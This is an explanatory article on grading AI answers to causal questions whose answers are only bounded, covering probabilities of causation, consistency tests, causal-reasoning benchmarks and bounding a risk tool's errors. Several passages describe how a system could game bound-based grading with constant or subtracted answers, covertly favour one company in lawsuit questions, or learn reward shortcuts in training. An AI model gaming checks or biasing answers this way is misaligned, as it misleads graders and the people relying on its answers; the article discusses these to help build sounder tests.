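New data and new assumptions both rule out some populations that were consistent with what was known before. In *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, Maringgele and Etesami (2026) calculate in advance how much an experiment is guaranteed to narrow the bounds. In the observational data for their example, 20% of people take a treatment and have the outcome, 10% take it and don't have the outcome, 30% have the outcome without the treatment, and 40% have neither. These data put PNS between 0 and 0.6.

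Measuring the outcome rate in one arm of an experiment guarantees a range no wider than 0.5, and measuring it in both arms guarantees 0.4. The actual result may be much better than the guarantee. Tian and Pearl's formulas give these ranges for three results that the observational data permit:

| Outcome rate if treated | Outcome rate if untreated | PNS |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | exactly 0.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 to 0.4 |
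| 20% | 60% | exactly 0 |

Before the experiment, a grader has to give the answers 0 and 0.6 the same mark, although either could turn out to be exactly right.

A grader who has the budget for only some of the possible experiments must choose which to run. Maringgele and Etesami prove that finding the best set within a budget is NP-hard in general. They also give two quick checks on the causal diagram that identify experiments with no guaranteed benefit. In their tests, these checks removed 50% to 88% of the candidate experiments on average.

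If an experiment could show each man's outcome both with and without the drug, we could calculate PNS by counting. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual distribution "realizable" if the available physical operations can produce samples from it. Trials and surveys can't sample both outcomes in the same man, so they can only constrain PNS. Sometimes the constraints are enough to determine it, as when the survey of men in the drug example fixed PNS at 49%.

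### Wrong answers that pass

The width of a key is also the chance that a random guess passes, if every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Such a guess passes the PNS question about the drug trial 21% of the time, and the PN question about a trial participant, whose key runs from 57% to 100%, 43% of the time.

Some mistakes pass far more often than guesses do. A system that confuses PNS with the average effect will subtract 0.21 from 0.49 and answer 0.28, which passes because it is the lower bound. Subtraction gives a passing answer to every PNS question based only on trial data, provided that the treatment doesn't lower the outcome rate.

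Another system might treat the two potential outcomes as independent, which gives about 0.39. Answers calculated this way also lie inside the range for every trial, so passing these questions is not evidence that a system's reasoning allows for the missing information.

Adding observational data can expose the subtraction error. For the men in the drug example, PNS is exactly 0.49, so an answer of 0.28 fails. But for the women, PNS is 0.279, which happens to equal the average effect, so an answer that makes the same error still passes.

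A constant answer can do even better. Mueller and colleagues imagine a scarce vaccine against a deadly virus. Among people over sixty, 57% survive if vaccinated and 37% if not, a gain of 20 points. Among younger people, 55% survive if vaccinated and 45% if not, a gain of 10 points. Based on these gains, it might seem best to vaccinate older people first.

The trial does not show which age group should come first, because the ranges for the share of people the vaccine would save overlap. Mueller and colleagues note that observational data could narrow the ranges and put younger people first. For example, suppose 85% of younger people survived when they chose for themselves whether to have the vaccine. At most 45% would survive if nobody had it, so the vaccine must save at least 40%.

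| Group and data | Range for PNS | Chance that a random guess passes | Constant answer of 0.40 | Difference between the survival rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, trial only | 0.20 to 0.57 | 37% | passes | 0.20 passes |
| Younger, trial only | 0.10 to 0.55 | 45% | passes | 0.10 passes |
| Older, with observational data | 0.20 to 0.40 | 20% | passes | 0.20 passes |
| Younger, with observational data | 0.40 to 0.55 | 15% | passes | 0.10 fails |

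A system that answers 0.40 every time passes all four questions, while random guessing passes 1.2 of them on average. But that answer doesn't help a health authority decide whom to vaccinate first. A system that subtracts the survival rates passes three of the four and puts the wrong group first.

Answers inside the bounds can also lead to opposite decisions. Suppose 90 people in a trial get a drug and 90 get a placebo, and 60 people on the drug and 42 on the placebo develop a rash. The drug caused at least 18 of the 60 rashes in its group, and at most 48, because only 48 of every 90 people stay free of a rash without it. For a participant who got the drug, developed a rash and is suing the manufacturer, PN is therefore between 0.30 and 0.80.

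A civil court asks whether the drug more probably than not caused the rash. An answer of 0.4 favors the manufacturer and 0.6 favors the plaintiff, but both pass because they fall inside the bounds. A system could therefore favor one company by answering 0.4 whenever that company is the defendant and 0.6 whenever a rival is, and the grading would never penalize it.

A grader can look for this bias by asking the same question twice with the names swapped. The bounds can't show which number is right, but identical data should produce identical answers. Irrelevant details can change a language model's answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found that one model's forecasts of stock returns became significantly less consistent with each other when some of the questions mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

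### Answers that cannot all be true

Two answers can each fall within its bounds and still contradict each other. In the drug trial, the probability of benefit lies between 0.28 and 0.49 and the probability of harm between 0 and 0.21. Suppose a system answers 0.30 for benefit and 0.20 for harm. Benefit minus harm must equal the average effect, which is 0.28, but these answers differ by only 0.10.

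Counting survivors shows the contradiction. If the drug benefits 30% of men and 49% survive with it, then 19% survive either way. Adding the 20% whom it would harm gives a survival rate of 39% without the drug, but the rate in the trial was 21%. The benefit must exceed the harm by 28 percentage points, so a benefit of 30% requires a harm of 2%, and a harm of 20% requires a benefit of 48%. If a system picked both numbers at random from inside their ranges, their difference would be within one percentage point of 28 only about 9% of the time.

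With trial data alone, any one of PNS, PN and PS determines the other two. Tian and Pearl show that, when assignment is random, PN equals PNS divided by the outcome rate in the treated group, and PS equals PNS divided by the share of the untreated group without the outcome. If PNS is 0.35, then PN is 0.35/0.49, or 0.71, and PS is 0.35/0.79, or 0.44. Answers of 0.30 for PNS and 0.90 for PN both pass, but they are inconsistent because a PN of 0.90 requires a PNS of 0.44.

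When the data combine an experiment with an observational study, two numbers are free instead of one. The eight group shares must satisfy six equations, and choosing PN and PS fixes whatever remains. Any PN inside its range is compatible with any PS inside its own range, because PN concerns people who took the treatment and PS concerns people who avoided it. Asking for PN and PS therefore never produces a contradiction. Asking for PNS as well can, because

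PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x', y') × PS.

In the lawsuit over Mr. A, PNS ranges from 0.002 to 0.016 and PS from 0.002 to 0.031. An answer that gives a PNS of 0.002 and a PS of 0.03 is within both bounds, but the two values can't both be right. Because PN is exactly 1, PNS = 0.001 + 0.486 × PS, so a PS of 0.03 implies a PNS of about 0.016. In a population of 2,000, a PNS of 0.002 means the drug would kill 4 people. A PS of 0.03 means it would kill about 31, the 2 takers it did kill and about 29 of the avoiders who survived.

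Checking the answers in pairs isn't always enough. In Maringgele and Etesami's example, suppose the experiment finds a rate of 50% in both arms. PN then lies between 0 and 0.5, PS between 0 and 0.75, and PNS between 0 and 0.4. Consider these answers:

| Quantity | Answer | Range |
|---|---|---|
| PN | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| PS | 0.50 | 0 to 0.75 |
| PNS | 0.20 | 0 to 0.40 |

Any two of these values can be true together. A PN of 0.50 and a PNS of 0.20 are consistent if PS is 0.25, and a PS of 0.50 and a PNS of 0.20 are consistent if PN is 0. But all three can't be true together, because a PN of 0.50 and a PS of 0.50 require a PNS of 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.30.

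Answers about a population and its subgroups can each fall within their bounds and still conflict. In Mueller and colleagues' vaccine trial with two ancestry groups of equal size, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 0.55 to 0.75 in one group, 0 to 0.25 in the other, and 0.275 to 0.50 overall. Answers of 0.60 for the first group, 0.05 for the second and 0.50 overall all pass, but the two group answers imply an overall PNS of 0.325.

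### Testing whether one population fits every answer

A grader can find all such conflicts with the linear program that produced the bounds. Each answer adds one equation in the shares of the eight groups. For example, an answer of 0.30 for the probability of benefit adds p101 + p100 = 0.30, and an answer of 0.20 for harm adds p011 + p010 = 0.20.

The solver then looks for eight shares that fit the data and every answer. If it finds them, they describe a population in which all the answers are true. If no such shares exist, at least one answer is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

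Systems round their answers, so the grader should allow for small differences. One way is to let each answer move by up to e and have the solver find the smallest e that makes the answers consistent. For answers of 0.30 for benefit and 0.20 for harm, the smallest e is 0.09, which changes them to 0.39 and 0.11. For the three answers in the table, it is about 0.06.

The tolerance has to suit the size of the quantities. In the lawsuit, a PNS of 0.002 and a PS of 0.03 each need to move by only 0.009 to agree with each other. A tolerance of one percentage point would therefore pass the pair, even though the first implies 4 deaths and the second 31. A tolerance equal to a small fraction of each key's width would avoid this.

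Andrews and Sarkar use the same measure for ordinary forecasts. It comes from a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. He proved that a set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution exactly when no combination of bets at those odds is certain to win money. A combination that is certain to win is called a Dutch book.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model put the chance that a stock's return would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations at 40.00%, between 0 and 1 at 38.33%, and between −1 and 1 at 81.67%. The first two figures add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each narrow interval and sells a third of a unit on the wide one makes about 0.011 units whatever the stock does. They show that the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the smallest amount by which the answers must move to become consistent.

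This test doesn't require outcomes, so it works on questions that observation can never settle. Andrews and Sarkar applied it to 15 language models, asking each model 14 separate questions about the next day's return for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average inconsistency ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. An inconsistency of 0.199 means that at least one answer in a typical set has to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set consistent.

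Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More consistent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). But a forecaster can be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by 150%.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single query, the inconsistency almost disappeared. A grader should therefore choose how to ask related questions based on the purpose of the test. Separate sessions test whether the system gives compatible answers to users who each ask only one question, while a single session tests whether it can make its answers compatible when the questions are asked together.

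*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests selected relationships instead, such as the rule that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Tian and Pearl's equation combines two products of this form. Selected checks are easier to explain to a benchmark's readers, but they detect only the conflicts someone thought to look for.

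Once the linear program finds a population that fits both the data and the answers, no other consistency test on them can reject the answers under the same assumptions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) makes a similar point about de Finetti's theorem. If a system's probabilities pass the theorem's test, some distribution fits all of them, so no other consistency test on the same probabilities can reject them. To find a fault in the counterfactual answers, the grader needs new questions, new data or new assumptions.

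A system can still pass with a badly mistaken picture of the world. Consider two systems that answer every question about the drug trial:

| Question | System that assumes no harm | System that assumes nobody survives both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of benefit | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Probability of harm | 0 | 0.21 |
| PN | 0.57 | 1 |
| PS | 0.35 | 0.62 |

Both columns pass the joint test because they describe the populations at the two ends of the range, but at least one must be badly wrong. Andrews likewise warns that a system can be perfectly coherent and still have terrible beliefs.

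### One person and many people

An answer outside the bounds can be right if the system knows more about a person than the grader does. Suppose 100 patients share the same recorded facts, and a trial in such patients found that 40% survive with a treatment and 20% without it. The average probability that the treatment would save a patient is then between 0.2 and 0.4, but an individual patient's probability can be outside that range.

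| Answers for the 100 patients | Average | Answers inside 0.2 to 0.4 | Average inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | 0.30 | 100 | yes |
| 0.9 for 30 patients, 0.05 for 70 | 0.305 | 0 | yes |
| 1 for 30 patients, 0 for 70 | 0.30 | 0 | yes |
| 0.9 for 60 patients, 0.05 for 40 | 0.56 | 0 | no |

A system with access to a genetic test might have good reason to answer 0.9 for 30 patients and 0.05 for the other 70. If the grader checks each answer separately, all 100 fail, while a system that knows nothing about the patients and answers 0.3 passes every time. A system that knew each patient's response type perfectly would answer only 0 or 1 and would also fail every time.

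Mueller and colleagues explain the puzzle with a coin toss. Someone can bet a dollar on heads or on tails and wins half the time either way. From these rates alone, the chance of benefiting from a bet on heads, rather than tails, is between 0 and 0.5. Considering how the coin determines the winner narrows it to exactly 0.5, because a bet on heads wins and a bet on tails loses whenever the coin lands heads. For a person who knows that the coin landed heads, the chance is 1, which doesn't conflict with 0.5 because that answer is for a toss with an unknown result.

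People with different information can therefore give different correct answers about the same case. Dawid and colleagues return to Ann, who took aspirin for a headache and recovered. An onlooker who sees her take the aspirin may infer that her headache is unusually bad, and so expect her to respond less well than the people in the trial. Ann already knew how bad it was, so she learns nothing new from her own decision.

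Dawid, Musio and Fienberg list three conditions for applying group data to one person. All three depend on the background information that the person making the judgment has about her:

- In the study, treated and untreated people with that background must have the same mix of potential outcomes.
- Given her background, learning which treatment she took must reveal nothing more about how she would respond.
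- Her potential outcomes must be comparable with those of the people in the study who share her background.

Randomization can satisfy the condition about the study but not the two conditions about Ann, which Dawid and colleagues say need detailed justification in each case. A question writer can satisfy those two by stating that Ann is a randomly chosen participant in the trial and that nothing else is known about her, and an answer outside the bounds is then wrong.

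Musio and Dawid give an example with real data. Anders, who is 20, had a COVID-19 vaccine and developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Only about 3 in 10,000 people like him develop it within 28 days of vaccination. But myocarditis is so much rarer without the vaccine that the probability the vaccine caused his case is at least 0.97.

Suppose a system also knows that Anders had a viral infection that week, which is another possible cause of myocarditis, and answers 0.5. That answer might be reasonable, even though it is far below the bound. But the average answer across the patients the bound covers must still be at least 0.97, so a system that answers 1 for everyone else can answer 0.5 for at most 6 of every 100 of them.

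When the cases are a sample, grading should allow for chance variation in their average. If the treatment would save 30% of all patients of a certain kind, the share it would save in a random group of 100 has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. A perfectly informed system's average would vary by the same amount.

Checking only the average creates a different problem, because a system could assign 0.9 to 30 patients at random and still pass. A trial offers a way to test the individual answers. The grader collects the system's answers before treatment, using only facts recorded by then, and groups the participants by answer. As in Deja's method, the groups depend only on facts from before treatment, so the trial's survival rates give a valid range for each one. Here is one possible result for a large trial with the same overall rates of 40% and 20%:

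| System's answer | Share of participants | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated | Range for PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 96% | 6% | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 70% | 16% | 26% | 0 to 0.16 |

Each answer now lies inside its own range, so the system had information about who would benefit. If it had assigned the answers at random, both groups would have had survival rates of about 40% and 20%, and both answers would have fallen outside the range of 0.2 to 0.4.

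### Building a test that lets fewer errors through

Narrow keys reduce the number of lucky passes, but their positions matter too. The vaccine questions include two fairly narrow keys, and 0.40 passes both. If a test has keys near 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, no single answer repeated for every question will pass often. Question writers can also choose data for which common errors fall outside the key. In the men's trial and survey, for example, subtraction gives the average effect, 0.28, while PNS is 0.49.

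The results should include the pass rate of the best constant answer, which is the number that lies inside the most keys. If a system passes 80% of the questions and the best constant passes 70%, the system has gained a third of the 30 percentage points available above the constant. The best constant passes every vaccine question, so no system can show skill on those questions. Pass rates for subtraction and for the independence formula are also useful, since both calculations pass every PNS question based on a beneficial trial alone.

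Constants are even less useful when the grader asks several questions about the same data. In the drug trial, a system that answers 0.40 for benefit also has to answer 0.12 for harm, and about 0.82 for PN and 0.51 for PS. To do this, it has to work out how the quantities are related. The grader can report the share of question sets that pass the joint test alongside the share of single answers that pass.

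Asking for the range removes most of the remaining chance of passing by luck. If the grader accepts each end within 0.01 of the correct value, a system that picks two random numbers and puts them in order has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching 0.28 and 0.49, compared with a 21% chance of passing with one random number. Asking for the range also exposes a system that favors one side in a lawsuit. In the rash case, the correct range is 0.30 to 0.80 whoever the defendant is, so the grader can detect a system that shifts it to help one company.

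## How AI systems have been tested on such questions

Several studies test or train language models on causal questions, but none described here trains or grades a model by whether its answer lies inside identified bounds. The closest ones give credit for recognizing that the data don't determine an answer, or avoid the difficulty by asking questions with a single correct answer. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) compare their benchmark with many others and describe none of them as using bounds as an answer key.

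### Credit for abstaining

CausalDS tests whether an AI model can work as a data analyst. Each test scene starts with a randomly generated causal model whose equations stay hidden. A language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story about them, and an automated audit checks the story against the causal diagram. CausalDS also generates a table of data, in which noisy measurements often replace important variables. The AI model being tested gets the story and the table, can run code, and submits an answer for automatic grading.

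In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their land. Soil permeability, which nobody has recorded, affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil erodes. The subsidy is an instrument, but it identifies at most the effect of irrigation on erosion at farms where the subsidy changes the decision. The average effect across all farms is not identified, and an AI system gets credit only for giving that answer.

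At least seven of the twelve models failed this question in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the effect was linear, although this wasn't in the story. Kimi K2.6 worked out the correct argument, then guessed that the grader expected a different answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled that an instrument gives only bounds when the treatment is yes-or-no, and it got full credit for abstaining, without calculating the bounds.

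The benchmark's "realistic" exam has 100 tasks. The headline pass rate covers about a third of them and is 96.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 81.4% for Opus 4.8. It combines questions that have a definite answer with questions on which the model should abstain, and a model can do well on one kind but poorly on the other. The last column below comes from a second, harder exam with 200 tasks.

| Model | Overall pass rate | Definite answers | Abstention | Abstention, hard exam |
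|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 96.3% | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 100% | 60.4% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 88.9% | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 96.3% | 59.2% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 82.5% | 52.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 88.5% | 29.1% | 35.2% |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same overall rate, but Opus answered every definite question correctly and missed two-fifths of the tasks that call for abstention. The realistic exam has only 16 such tasks, so the rates on them are imprecise. Over three runs, Opus was right 29 times out of 48 and Astra 46 times. The hard exam has 56 such tasks, which makes Astra's lead there more convincing. Fable's results on the realistic exam include some safety refusals.

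Across both exams, models wrongly treated a quantity as identified 796 times, and 502 of those cases involved an instrument like the subsidy. They made the opposite mistake when a treatment worked only through a recorded mediator. An analyst can then calculate the effect despite a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome, but many models treated the hidden cause as making this impossible. Training a model only to abstain more often might therefore make this second error more common.

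### Intervals around a single value

CausalDS also asks for 95% intervals, but only scores them when the quantity is point-identified. The intervals are meant to express estimation error. For an effect, the score is

[width + 40 × (distance by which the interval misses the true value)] / (1 + size of the true value),

and lower is better. If the true effect is 0.20, an interval from 0.10 to 0.30 scores 0.17. An interval from 0.22 to 0.26 scores 0.70, because it misses by 0.02. When averaging across tasks, Leban and colleagues cap each score at 10 so that one very bad interval can't dominate.

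The exam's numerical score combines the average of these capped scores with the median error of the single-number estimates. On the realistic exam, Astra scores 0.51 and Opus 4.8 scores 0.75. On the hard exam, they score 1.48 and 2.24, and GLM 5.3 has the best score, 0.99. Without the cap, Astra's average interval score on the hard exam would be 41.8, compared with 1.6 for GLM 5.3.

Only 39% of the models' 95% intervals for effects contained the true value. In nearly three-quarters of the misses, the interval's center was close enough to the true value, but the interval was too narrow. A model that understates ordinary estimation error this badly might also report bounds that are too narrow when its data come from a small study, although the benchmark doesn't test this.

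The interval score would not work for grading bounds. Suppose a generator creates a population in which a drug saves 35% of men, with the familiar survival rates of 49% and 21%. The correct bounds, 0.28 to 0.49, score 0.16, while a lucky guess of 0.34 to 0.36 gets a better score of 0.01. So even a test writer who knows the true value has to grade a range against the bounds.

### What abstention leaves out

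Rewarding abstention discourages unsupported answers, but it ignores that the data can still rule some answers out. Suppose researchers offer a drug to a random half of a group of patients, and nobody else can get it. Of every 100 patients offered the drug, 80 take it and recover, 10 take it and don't recover, and 10 decline it. Of every 100 patients not offered the drug, 30 recover.

If everybody took the drug, between 80% and 90% would recover, depending on how it would affect the people who declined it. If nobody took it, 30% would recover. The average effect is therefore between 50 and 60 percentage points. It isn't point-identified, so a test like CausalDS would treat these answers as follows:

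| Answer | Credit when only abstaining counts | Credit when the key is the range |
|---|---|---|
| "Cannot be determined" | full | little or none |
| 50 to 60 points | none | full |
| Positive, if the question asks only for the sign | none | full |
| −20 points | none | none |

Under the abstention rule, a correct range gets the same mark as an answer with the direction of the effect wrong. A doctor would also learn much more from "between 50 and 60 points" than from "cannot be determined".

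The rule has this problem because CausalDS determines whether a quantity is identified from the causal diagram alone. Even when the diagram doesn't identify a quantity in general, a particular dataset can narrow its range greatly or even give its exact value, as the survey did for the share of men whom a drug saves (49%). A grader who uses bounds has to calculate them from the actual frequencies.

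Not every abstention question can become a range question. If an outcome has no fixed maximum, such as soil erosion in tons per hectare, the average among the people or farms whose treated outcome nobody observed could be arbitrarily high, and the range may be infinite. About 40% of the scenes in both exams have yes-or-no outcomes and would be the easiest to convert. The others would need a stated limit on the outcome.

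Leban and colleagues describe two other benchmarks that score abstention. CausalT5k penalizes both unsupported answers and excessive refusals, and CauGym requires a fixed phrase when a question lacks the necessary information. From their descriptions, these benchmarks also test only whether a model recognizes that information is missing, not whether it can work out what the available information implies.

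### Getting the assumptions right

A model has to choose the right assumptions before it can calculate bounds. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores this step separately from the calculation. It has 174 questions about real datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, a model must name the research design, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and the exact effect it is estimating. It must also give an estimate and a standard error.

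GPT-5.3 chose the right general design for 81% of the questions, but got every part of the specification right for only 38%. Even so, 83% of its estimates fell inside the reference analysis's confidence interval, so a grader who checked only the final number would have missed most of the mistakes.

Mismatched labels and a repeated dataset account for some of the gap. In 28 questions, the model named one kind of local effect where the answer key had another. If those answers had no other errors, counting them as correct would raise the share of correct specifications to 54%. Another 24 failures came from one textbook dataset that the benchmark uses repeatedly. Without those questions, the share would be 44%.

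The errors on that dataset still matter to anyone who wants a model to derive bounds. The description listed 25 characteristics that the analyst should have controlled for, and it didn't state that the treatment was randomly assigned. But the model treated the study as a randomized trial and controlled for nothing.

The same mistake would change a set of bounds. In the earlier job-training example, people chose for themselves whether to train, and the data alone put PNS between 0 and 0.65. If a model's answer assumed random assignment, its bounds would be 0.30 to 0.60. Even with correct arithmetic, those bounds would imply that training helps at least 30% of people, when the data are consistent with it helping nobody. Graders should therefore ask for the assumptions as well as the two numbers, so that they can tell a false assumption from a calculation error.

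Partial credit can also hide a false assumption. Sawarni and colleagues compare two confidence intervals by dividing the length of their overlap by the total length they cover together. On that measure, the false range of 0.30 to 0.60 would score 0.46 against the correct one.

### Training on questions with computable answers

Reinforcement learning needs answers that can be checked automatically, and answers to causal questions can be checked this way if the question supplies the whole causal model. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, generated causal diagrams with ten yes-or-no variables and gave AI models every probability needed to calculate the answer. The questions covered what an observation implies about another variable, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals.

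Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the reward depended on the model's final probabilities being within 0.01 of the correct ones, and the rest on using the right format. For comparison, they trained other copies by supervised learning to give the correct answer without reasoning.

At 7 billion parameters and above, reinforcement learning gave better results when models were trained on one kind of question and tested on another. It also did better when training and testing both used observation questions, or both used intervention questions. It reduced mistakes such as ignoring a dependency between variables, and the trained models did especially well on complicated questions. Part of the advantage came from reasoning, since the 32-billion-parameter model did better on observation and intervention questions by reasoning with no extra training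 than by answering directly after supervised training.

When trained and tested on counterfactual questions, however, models of every size did worse with reinforcement learning than with supervised learning. In the reasoning that Lu and colleagues examined, no model tried the standard method, which represents the actual and hypothetical worlds together in one diagram. Describing this method in the prompt made little difference. After training, the smallest models often stopped calculating and guessed. These failures suggest that a reward helps little if a model almost never reaches the right answer by reasoning, though they may not occur in current models, which are much stronger.

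The questions avoid the identification problem because the causal model specifies how a variable would respond under each condition. Lu and colleagues' generator draws the response to each combination of causes separately at random, so if a treatment directly affects survival, a patient's outcomes with and without it are independent. Trial data are consistent with a range of PNS values, and the independence assumption reduces that range to one value. An AI model trained on such questions might learn to assume independence even when a question gives no reason to.

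A developer could keep the automatic reward but replace the single correct answer with two bounds. Rewarding any number inside the bounds would be riskier, because a model could learn to subtract the two survival rates.

An earlier test avoided the identification problem by using arithmetic. In *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, González and Nori (2024) asked models whether each number from 1 to 400 was divisible by 6, and whether it would be if it were divisible by 3. They used the answers to calculate the PN and PS of divisibility by 3 for divisibility by 6.

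Here both potential outcomes are known for every number. If a number that isn't divisible by 3 were made divisible by 3, it would also be divisible by 6 if it is even, but not if it is odd. Of the 267 numbers not divisible by 3, 134 are even, so PS is 0.50. No number divisible by 6 would still be divisible by 6 if it weren't divisible by 3, so PN is exactly 1. Monotonicity holds because becoming divisible by 3 never stops a number from being divisible by 6.

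GPT-4's answers gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. This shows that the model could apply a known rule to hypothetical cases, which GPT-3.5 did much less reliably. It doesn't show how a model would handle a drug trial, where no rule gives the outcome each patient would have had in the other group. The two probabilities are also averages over many answers, so errors about different numbers can cancel out.

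### A network that outputs bounds

Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, trained a network to estimate bounds directly from data. The network, which is not a language model, takes a table of observations and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of a causal quantity. The user reads the bounds from the ends of that distribution.

The training examples come from randomly generated causal models. For each model, a program draws a sample of observations and calculates the true value of the quantity. When the treatment and outcome are both yes-or-no and have a hidden common cause, the program randomly chooses what share of the population falls into each of eight groups, the same eight that Tian and Pearl used in their linear program. Many populations can produce similar observations, so the network learns to spread its prediction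 over all the values those populations had.

This works only if the training populations include every possible kind. Bellot and Dhir prove that theirs do when each observed variable has a limited number of values. They also prove that, with enough data, a sufficiently capable network gives probability to exactly the values in the identified set. The shape of the distribution inside the set still depends on how the program generated the populations, so its peak is not evidence about the true value.

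They tested the network on pairs of yes-or-no variables and compared it with a slower statistical method called Gibbs sampling:

| Observations | Network: coverage | Network: average width | Gibbs sampling: average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The network took 4 to 25 milliseconds per dataset, while Gibbs sampling took more than a second. Bellot and Dhir report almost no coverage failures in these tests, but the narrower ranges at small sample sizes are more impressive, because a range of 0 to 1 would have no coverage failures either.

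The tests cover only cases that have exact formulas, and a grader with a linear program doesn't need the network for those. The network could be more useful for problems with many variables, where exact methods are slow, but these experiments don't show how accurate it would be there.

A user also has to decide where to cut off the distribution. Bellot and Dhir state that an interval containing 95% of the distribution covers the whole identified set in about 95% of large samples. That seems to conflict with their other result, that the distribution eventually spreads over the whole identified set, because an interval that leaves out 5% of such a distribution must also leave out some possible values.

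### Bounding an AI system's own errors

Researchers can also use bounds to measure an AI system's mistakes when the results of following its advice were not observed. For example, a program might recommend either release or cash bail for each defendant, while a judge makes the decision. Releasing someone who is then rearrested counts as an error, as does imposing bail on someone who would not have been rearrested after release. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, because it depends on how a defendant on bail would have behaved if released.

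In this invented trial, the judge sees the program's recommendations for a random half of 2,000 defendants:

| Judge sees the advice? | Program recommends | Released and rearrested | Released, not rearrested | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Release | 60 | 540 | 100 |
| No | Bail | 45 | 105 | 150 |
| Yes | Release | 72 | 608 | 20 |
| Yes | Bail | 30 | 70 | 200 |

Among the first 1,000 defendants, the program was wrong about at least 60 people it would have released and 105 for whom it recommended bail. It may also have been wrong about any of the 250 whom the judge put on bail. Its error rate is therefore between 16.5% and 41.5%.

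Comparing the program with the judge gives a narrower range, because they make the same errors whenever they agree. If k of the 100 people whom the judge put on bail against the program's advice would have been rearrested, then

program's errors − judge's errors = (105 − 45) + k − (100 − k) = 2k − 40.

Since k can be anything from 0 to 100, the program makes between 40 fewer and 160 more errors than the judge.

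The second half of the trial narrows the range again. Because assignment was random, the same number of people in each half would be rearrested if released, ignoring sampling error. Of the 700 people the program recommends releasing, at least 72 and at most 700 − 608 = 92 would be rearrested if released. In the first half, 60 of them were released and rearrested, so k is between 12 and 32. The program alone therefore makes between 16 fewer and 24 more errors per 1,000 defendants than the judge alone.

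The effect of showing the judge the advice can be calculated as a single number rather than a range, assuming that the advice affects rearrests only through his decision. With the advice, he releases 3 fewer people who are rearrested and 33 more who are not. That means 33 fewer cases of unnecessary bail, so he makes 36 fewer errors in total. The program alone would make 20 to 60 more errors than the judge with its advice, so the judge with the advice does better even though the program's exact error rate is unknown.

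Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and applied it to a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received recommendations from a pretrial risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and the risk assessment alone generally did worse than the judge.
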